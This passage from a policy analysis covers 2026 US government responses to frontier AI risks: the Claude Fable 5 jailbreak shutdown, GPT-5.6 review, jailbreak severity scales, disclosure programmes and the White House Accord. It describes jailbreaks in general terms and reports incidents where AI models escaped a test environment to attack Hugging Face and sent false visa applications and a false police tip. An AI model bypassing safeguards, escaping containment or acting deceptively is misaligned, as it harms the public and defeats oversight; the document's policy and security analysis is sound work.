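Anthropic wanted this work to lead to binding rules, which it said should "be codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". Amodei had made a similar proposal two days before the shutdown, calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also thought the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, provided there were protections against political favouritism. Anthropic therefore accepted that the government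 should be able to stop a release, but objected to the evidence and procedure in this case.

Anthropic's requests also served its interests. A company that already pays for expensive safeguards benefits when its rivals have to do the same, and Sacks had accused Anthropic in October of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. Anthropic's concessions are also weak evidence that the government had been right about the jailbreak, because the company had filed to go public, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its models at will.

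### How the government handled GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when officials asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. According to its source, officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results give that description some support. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the flagship version was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, while using about a third as many output tokens. It also reported that the model did not reach the Critical cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework.

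OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June for around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* noted that the administration's criteria for approving them were unclear. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given its approval (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July.

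| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Reported reason | A jailbreak that threatened national security | "Mythos-like" capability |
| Form | Binding export control | Request |
| Access in the meantime | None | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Time until general access | 19 days from the shutdown | 13 days from the preview |

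OpenAI was officially free to refuse the request. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. One person familiar with the Fable decision had already called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

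OpenAI cooperated but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. Its objection resembles Anthropic's. Both companies were waiting for officials to finish a testing process that the executive order had only just called for.

### Why the government acted against Anthropic first

The administration mainly cited capability. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's capabilities, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. According to New Kerala (2026), Sacks added that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, so it could hardly dismiss a jailbreak as not serious.

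This argument has some force, because Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced so far, while the government was worried about what else the safeguards might be holding back. If rewording a request gets past one of Fable's defences, another trick might get further, and Anthropic agrees that the underlying model is better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The treatment of GPT-5.6 also suggests that the administration was applying some kind of capability test to other developers. But it never published that test, and nothing in the available accounts of Amazon's report shows Fable using its most dangerous abilities.

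The jailbreak also does not explain why the government suspended Mythos 5. Only trusted partners had that model, and it had fewer safeguards to bypass. Concern about foreign access explains the suspension better. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, many of them overseas, and later added about 50 more. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Other accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Concern about foreign access would also explain why the government used export law and why Mythos returned first to American organisations.

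Officials acted in haste, seemingly because they had no agreed procedure for checking a reported jailbreak, giving the developer time to respond, and restricting a model in stages. They went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later as the cautious course when dangerous capabilities may be reaching foreigners. That would be reasonable in a real emergency if the review afterwards were quick and open. But the department's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger, which made it hard for the company to answer the charge.

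Some observers suspected that the export controls were retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. In response, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never applied to an American business. Sacks denied that this dispute led to the export controls, according to Reece (2026). But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. An unnamed source also told Axios that the company had worsened tensions by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". If the source was right, the decision was not purely technical, because a reviewer's politics have no bearing on whether a jailbreak is dangerous.

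Simple revenge is a less likely explanation because OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House, also had to delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI had worked with officials from early on. Anthropic had notified the government of Fable's release several times without hearing an objection, according to a source close to the company, but it resisted when officials asked it to withdraw the model. Capability and foreign access probably explain why the government was watching Anthropic so closely, and the Pentagon dispute may have made officials less patient with the company. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered.

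### What a fair test would have needed

The government had a powerful sanction, but its action did poorly on the other three tests of evenness. The order covered one company, and nobody outside the administration knew what standard a model had to meet. The first evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its own AI models. Anthropic supplied the comparison with other models.

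For a fair test, CAISI could have started by running Amazon's prompts and code on every comparable model, with the same number of attempts and the same help from human experts. It would also have needed to try extending the jailbreak, since the government's best argument was that a small bypass of Fable might lead to a larger one.

The government would then have needed to judge the results against one published threshold, such as a specific amount of help with a working attack on well-defended software. It could have set a stricter threshold for models with greater underlying abilities, as long as it announced this in advance and applied it to GPT-5.6 too. Every developer whose model crossed the threshold should have had the same amount of time to fix the problem before losing access to the market.

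If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, consistently applying a rule based on the exploit demonstration alone would have required the government either to leave Fable available or to act against GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the older Claude models as well. An American order would have had little effect on Kimi K2.7.

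## A jailbreak severity scale written by companies for the whole industry

During the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Amazon, Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic published a draft severity scale in early July 2026, just after the model returned. In November the Frontier Model Forum released a similar scale intended for all developers. A shared scale could help meet one test of evenness, a common standard, because different companies could give the same finding the same rating. But both scales measure severity against what attackers can already get elsewhere, so a company's rating depends partly on how careful its competitors are.

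### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic calls its version the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It covers only cyberattacks and has five levels, from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
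- Breadth: how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

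The score for capability gain also falls if a jailbroken model gives many answers and only some of them work, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick the ones that do.

Graders add the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0. Graders may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. They might raise it because the model produced something dangerous enough on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix is available in the near term, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

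The ban on lowering the level makes it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing result after scoring. It helps less during scoring, because a company that wants a low rating can judge the capability gain to be small.

Within weeks of Fable's suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale on which the jailbreak that led to the suspension would probably have scored very low. Anthropic says that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, which implies little or no capability gain. The low score doesn't make the scale wrong, but officials were also worried about what else the same weakness might unlock. The breadth axis addresses that worry, but graders never reach it if they find no capability gain. They would need to try a technique on harder tasks before giving it a zero.

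### What the Frontier Model Forum changed

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 keeps the basic design. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents strikingly similar, though it found no confirmation that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, contributed to the new one. The table compares Anthropic's text with Tom's Hardware's account of version 1.0.

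| | Anthropic's draft (July) | Forum's version 1.0 (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Grouping | What the attacker gains; how quickly it becomes a real problem | Severity; likelihood |
| Top grade for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts | 3: attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
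| Zero for capability gain | Scoring stops at level 0 | Usual policies and security ratings apply |
| Hardest to discover (grade 0) | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure |
| Final result | Informational to critical | Low to critical |

The Forum grades all four components from 0 to 3. It treats capability gain as the most important, using it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should fix a weakness of simple addition. In a plain sum, a jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on everything else gets 10 points, while one that scores 3 for capability gain and 1 on everything else gets only 6, even though the second gives an attacker much more dangerous abilities.

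The new top grade for capability gain is harder to defend. Anthropic's draft measures capability gain by how much the output would help an expert attacker, which is roughly the same test for any model. If the Forum compares a jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, a mediocre model and an excellent one could both get a 3 when fully jailbroken. Outsiders would also struggle to check the grade, because normally only the developer can run a closed model without its safeguards.

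The change to discoverability looks like an improvement. Under Anthropic's draft, a company can lower a jailbreak's score by keeping the report confidential, even though a criminal may find the same technique independently. The Forum's criteria, as Tom's Hardware describes them, are based on the resources an attacker would need to find the technique.

Version 1.0 is provisional. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the system in the meantime. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to test the framework on various jailbreaks.

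### The same behaviour, two different ratings

Anthropic illustrates the role of existing tools with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the scale would treat the jailbreak as severe. Even if the technique were narrow, a grader could raise the level because the flaw was critical and the software was used around the world.

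Now suppose someone jailbreaks a current model and it finds the same flaw. Every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the baseline is higher, and the capability gain and final level are both zero even though the model did the same thing.

This makes sense when the baseline moves because defenders have fixed the problem. Companies have had years to patch Log4Shell, and a model that points it out today gives attackers nothing new. But the baseline also moves when attackers get better tools, including other AI models. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. An attacker can already buy that service on the black market or get help from a model with fewer safeguards, so the jailbreak would score zero unless it produced a better attack.

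The scale can apply unevenly because one developer's rating can depend on another's safeguards. Suppose Company A and Company B have equally capable models, but only A has spent heavily on safeguards. A researcher finds a rare jailbreak that gets A's model to write working exploits. If attackers can already get the same exploits from B's model, the finding at A scores zero. B's weak safeguards have lowered A's rating, and A has less reason to fix the problem. Once B's weaknesses are widely known, the next jailbreak of B's own model may score zero too, because it adds nothing to what attackers can already get from that model.

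FAR.AI found differences this large among real models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* treats the most weakly protected model as a reason for every developer to meet a minimum standard. On the Forum's scale, that same model can make jailbreaks of other models count as less severe, at least for tasks it performs as well as they do.

The baseline also influences which requests a company blocks. Anthropic wants Fable's classifiers to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable find and fix it too. This policy is reasonable for defensive work, where blocking one model would inconvenience defenders without stopping attackers. But under it, the release of a strong competitor with weak safeguards could reduce the range of requests that Fable should refuse.

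A moving baseline helps security teams with limited time decide what to fix first, since they should start with the jailbreaks that give attackers something new. It would also have helped officials in June, when they needed to know whether taking Fable offline would keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. But it is a poor way to judge whether companies meet a common standard, because a company can improve its score without improving its safeguards.

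The software industry's system for rating security flaws avoids this problem. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled its proposal on that system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The system's base score describes the flaw itself and stays fixed over time, while separate measures capture changing conditions such as whether attackers are using the flaw. A flaw in one company's product isn't rated less severe because a competitor's product has the same flaw.

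0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, goes further by giving a jailbreak more points if it works at several companies. In the worked example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak scores 6.95 out of 10. It affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and produces output with 80% fidelity. If it worked at only one of the five companies, with everything else unchanged, the score would fall to 5.95. Counting the companies affected suits an industry standard better in one respect, because a weakness shared by many companies is a bigger problem for the public than a weakness at one.

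The Forum could publish two ratings for each jailbreak. The first would describe what the jailbroken model can do, regardless of what else attackers could use, and would show whether the developer's safeguards had met the standard. The second would describe how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have, which would help decide how urgently to respond.

### Models that anyone can download

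The scale works poorly for open-weight models. A downloaded copy has no access controls to bypass, and anyone who can modify it gains little from a clever prompt. Most jailbreaks of an open-weight model would therefore score low or zero if the rules were applied strictly, because attackers already have access to the unrestricted version. The release itself may have made a new ability widely available, but neither scale rates it because a release is not a jailbreak. A developer could publish a highly capable model with almost no protection and get better jailbreak ratings than a careful competitor.

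Open-weight models also affect jailbreak ratings for closed models. They generally trail the best closed models, so a jailbreak of a leading closed model might deserve a high rating at first and a zero once a downloadable model can do the same work. That decline would be permanent, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

Anthropic allows graders to raise a rating when no near-term fix is available, which is true of most problems with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But the draft says scoring stops when capability gain is zero, and doesn't explain whether a grader could still raise the rating after that.

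Applying the four questions to the release instead of the jailbreak would work better. Before publishing the weights, a developer could remove the model's refusal training and measure how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools. Discovery would get the highest grade because anyone could download the model. Ease of deployment would depend on the skill and hardware needed to run it. The resulting rating would be comparable to that of a fully jailbroken closed model, and the developer would have it before deciding whether to release the weights.

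### Who wrote the scale

Anthropic drafted its scale with its Project Glasswing partners, while version 1.0 of the new framework comes from the Frontier Model Forum as a whole. Anthropic and three other companies founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to its *Publications* page. The Forum therefore includes most of the leading American developers, which gives it a better claim to speak for the industry than Anthropic had alone.

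Several important developers are not members, including Mistral, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and xAI, whose model did worst in FAR.AI's tests. Their models help to set the baseline for everyone, but they can influence the framework only by submitting comments as members of the public. Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either, since Google is a member and its Gemini 3.1 Pro was also cheap to break.

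The Frontier Model Forum usually develops its guidance through discussions among experts from its member companies and presents the result as an emerging industry consensus. This brings in people who have seen how safeguards fail in practice, but it also lets the companies subject to a rating choose how it works. Well before the Fable dispute, the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described the choice of baseline as unresolved and suggested that harmonised practices across the industry might help. In 2026, the members chose the baseline that makes the fewest jailbreaks look serious.

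### Who would do the scoring

The case for a shared vocabulary is strong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that without one, developers grade reports by their own criteria, which they often keep secret, and one company may give top severity to a finding that another considers minor. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave leads FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to companies and found the experience frustrating. They support Anthropic's scale and want developers to extend it to other catastrophic risks.

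Their main objection is that companies grade themselves. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside attacks, so they have a reason to understate the severity of a successful one. Developers may also worry about lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's dangers could help plaintiffs prove negligence, and a formal rating of "critical" would be such a record. Gleave would benefit from more independent testing, since FAR.AI tests models for developers before release, but the incentives he and Barton-Cooper describe are real.

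A published scale makes understatement easier to spot, because a researcher can score the same jailbreak and point to the axis where the company's score differs. Capability gain will be the hardest axis for researchers to dispute, because measuring it properly requires running the same task on rival models with comparable effort and checking existing hacking tools. Anthropic could do this for the Fable jailbreak, but most independent researchers could not. The company being rated would also choose which competitors to compare itself with.

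Companies cannot rate jailbreaks they never hear about, and many have no proper way to receive reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programmes they have. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe the technique and don't guarantee a reply.

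xAI tells researchers to send problems with its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. This is one researcher's experience, but a company that doesn't answer a report like that is unlikely to give it an honest severity score.

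Even the better programmes restrict what researchers can say. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports through bug bounties that require a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless the company consents to disclosure. Neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. This weakens any common scale, because nobody can compare two companies' ratings of a jailbreak if only one of them is allowed to know about it.

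Anthropic runs a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because of government pressure, since its programme for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction remains closed although the danger is at least as great.

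They propose that developers publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overrode the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the override would appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected company at once. The software industry has a precedent in the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that submits reports about AI systems through the Center's existing process, though developers can still choose whether to engage.

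The Forum's members have already agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but a company outside the Forum may never learn that a jailbreak found elsewhere also works on its model. An independent clearing house could warn every company. It could also measure capability gain once, against one list of models and tools, instead of letting each developer pick its own list.

### What a high rating would trigger

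No government appears to have tied any action to a level on either scale. Anthropic wants its scale to help developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms, but doesn't specify what should happen at each level. A critical rating creates no duty to notify officials, fix the problem by a deadline or withdraw the model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the order against Fable unprecedented. Another government facing a similar report today would still have to improvise its response.

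Attaching consequences to the ratings would make the scale more useful, but it would also worsen the problems with self-grading. If a critical rating could take a model off the market, its developer would have a strong incentive to rate the jailbreak as only high. Because the baseline moves, a company ordered to fix a jailbreak could also argue that its duty lapsed when a competitor released a model that does the same thing without a jailbreak. A law could avoid this by setting the baseline as of the date the jailbreak was reported.

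*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, proposes that government agencies, rather than companies, define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The standards agency NIST would develop the levels with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies, and they would publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would be modelled on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory that handles a dangerous virus must meet the same biosafety level even if other laboratories are careless with theirs.

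## Federal pre-release testing and the White House Accord

Since June 2026 the US government has set up two voluntary safety schemes for leading AI developers. One lets federal agencies test new models before release. In the other, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies pledged to have their safety controls audited internally and externally. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) In principle, both could apply more evenly across companies than the improvised order against Claude Fable 5, which applied to one developer.

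### Up to 30 days of government access

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Fable shutdown. The order, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

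In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days. The developer also works with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early and can use it to strengthen their defences.

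The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, possibly well before its public release. The order sets a maximum but no minimum, so a three-day review would also comply. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes that an earlier, unsigned draft allowed 90 days.

Officials cannot use the order to block a release, although some of them had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, both the May draft and the final version rule out such an approval requirement. The final text states that nothing in the testing section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This restriction applies only to that section's powers, so it did not prevent the later order against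 Fable.

The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities, while company safety frameworks usually cover biological weapons as well. A model that is mediocre at hacking could still be very useful to someone making a pathogen. The order doesn't specify what should happen if officials find a serious danger. Presumably they would ask the developer to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6.

Some federal testing predated the new order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave the standards agency NIST access to major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the results. The new order opened testing to more companies but made the process more secret.

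### A framework that companies could read but not copy

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, without saying what it contained. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Administration staff presented the finished version to a larger group of companies the next day but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have largely had to rely on memory, according to Axios.

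People briefed at the 4 August meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, and one source summed up the government's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean".

The sources also described how a review would work:

- The model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of everyone who did.
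- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.
- Companies should submit versions as close as possible to the one they plan to release.

Testing a nearly finished model gives more reliable results, since an early version may behave quite differently. But it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems officials find and gives it more reason to resist a delay.

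The framework excludes open models and states explicitly that nothing in it restricts them once released. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) independently reported the exemption. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). No such change appears to have been announced since then. However, the framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September, so officials could have amended it without telling the public.

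The exemption lets a developer avoid review by releasing its model openly. If two companies build models that are equally good at hacking, only the one that keeps its model closed is asked to submit it. The technical reasons for treating open models differently hardly justify skipping a test before release, because the developer can't make the model private again afterward.

Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the framework was still evolving. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". That distinction seems right, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid the extra scrutiny. Publishing the rules on who should submit a model, who reviews it and how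 long they have would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

The secrecy is a particular problem for applying the rules evenly, because a company that cannot read them cannot tell whether a rival got easier terms. Even if it found out, it could not rely on the order in court, since the order creates no right enforceable against the government.

### From the Hugging Face breach to the Accord

In July two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The company's analysis found 17,600 hacking actions over about four days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. The administration came under pressure to respond because its new framework had no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

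On 29 September Trump signed the Accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the one-page text. Each company should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
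2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure any problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

The first layer fills a gap in the government's testing scheme, which reviews models when they are nearly finished. That review would probably come too late to prevent accidents like the one in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

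The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They added that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) argues that the Accord closely resembles the pledges President Biden obtained in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the earlier pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms, told Sanger that the Biden administration recognised at the time that voluntary pledges would not be enough. Sanger also reports that the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development process. The published wording is weaker because it would allow an external auditor or evaluator to visit only once a year.

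*Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary in AI Central's newsletter of the same name, dismisses the four layers as things every frontier lab already does. That goes too far, because several signatories would have to change their practices to fulfil the third and fourth layers properly, given the gaps in outside review and decision-making that the Future of Life Institute found in July.

Companies could also fulfil the Accord's commitments badly. According to a National Law Review analysis, the Accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A board committee that received an alarming report would have to ensure that the company fixed the problem, but the Accord does not require the committee to stop a release in the meantime.

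### Who did not sign

The White House invited more companies than the six that signed the accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing. So did leaders of the chip designer AMD and the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable non-signatories, because both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and Amazon has published its own safety framework.

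The accord also has no signatories based outside the United States. The missing companies include Mistral in France, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. Chinese companies were never likely to sign an accord at the White House, but their models compete with the signatories' models and will remain outside the accord's controls.

The Accord also says that every company "training and deploying frontier models" should have robust controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that far more companies deploy such models than train them. A bank or software company that builds a product on someone else's model might fall under that description even though it has made no promises.

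### The December deadlines

The original Accord had no dates. On 3 December the administration met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, and the White House announced several deadlines. The table follows CNA (2026).

| Deadline | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas | Agreed |
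| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Aim |

These dates make compliance with the Accord easier to check. Outsiders can ask each company in January who its auditor is, and a company that cannot answer will have missed a deadline.

The order of the steps is less reassuring. Companies must hire auditors a month before minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to measure the controls against. The board committees would meet by that same due date, when the auditors have had a month at most. The first reviews may confirm that the company has set up the right teams, but probably not that its controls work.

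The announcement also leaves unclear whether "minimum internal standards" will be the same at all six companies. If each company writes its own, one might require staff to investigate every attempt by a model to reach the internet while another requires only a monthly summary, and both could meet the deadline.

A shared standard would be better, but the companies would face legal risk if they wrote one together. Crowell & Moring warn that regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Government officials could reduce that risk by writing the minimum standard themselves.

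### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official.

The Force soon took a tougher tone than the Accord. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The department said that it had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide.

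The Force responded by announcing that all AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. They did not say how they would enforce this or what the penalty would be. Their statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the frontier labs and to a "critical national security obligation", but it cites no law. A company that refused to report could therefore anger the administration, but it is unclear which rule it would have broken.

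At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord. Michael will build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, but according to a White House account it did not discuss new laws or rules.

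The planned reporting system could help correct one weakness of the August framework, provided it covers companies that did not sign the Accord. It might not inform the public, since a warning to the government can stay confidential.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

Neither scheme has its own penalties, but the FTC might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise because the agency enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It generally treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions.

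The agency's case against the telehealth company Hims and Hers, filed in July, is a recent example. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026), the allegations include that the company deceived customers by sharing their health information with Meta, Snap and others despite assurances that the service protected their privacy. A court has yet to decide whether the allegations are true.

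The same argument could apply to AI safety. Suppose a signatory tells customers in February that an independent auditor checks its safeguards, but the company has never hired one. The FTC could argue that customers chose the product partly because of a false claim. The Accord would help the FTC's case, because the signatories say in it that they want to build "trust with customers and the public" and that each company is "committed" to the controls and audits. AI Central complains that the text uses "should" throughout, but that final commitment is more definite.

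Vaguer promises would be harder to enforce. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", or that it had never aimed to hold a board meeting by the end of January. The agency would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is easier for an advertisement than for a document signed at the White House.

A deception case also needs a deceptive statement. Microsoft never promised under the Accord to hire an external auditor, so it would not be breaking a promise if it didn't hire one. The FTC could still act if Microsoft misled customers in its own marketing. But it could not use this theory to hold all developers to the same standard, since each company would be liable only for what it had said and could lower its legal risk by promising less.

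The ban on unfair practices applies more broadly because it doesn't depend on a company having made a promise. The FTC could use it against any company within its jurisdiction whose rogue AI system harmed consumers. But the agency would normally act after the harm, and it would still have to show that the conduct was unfair without an agreed safety standard to judge it by.

### Where the FTC's investigation stands

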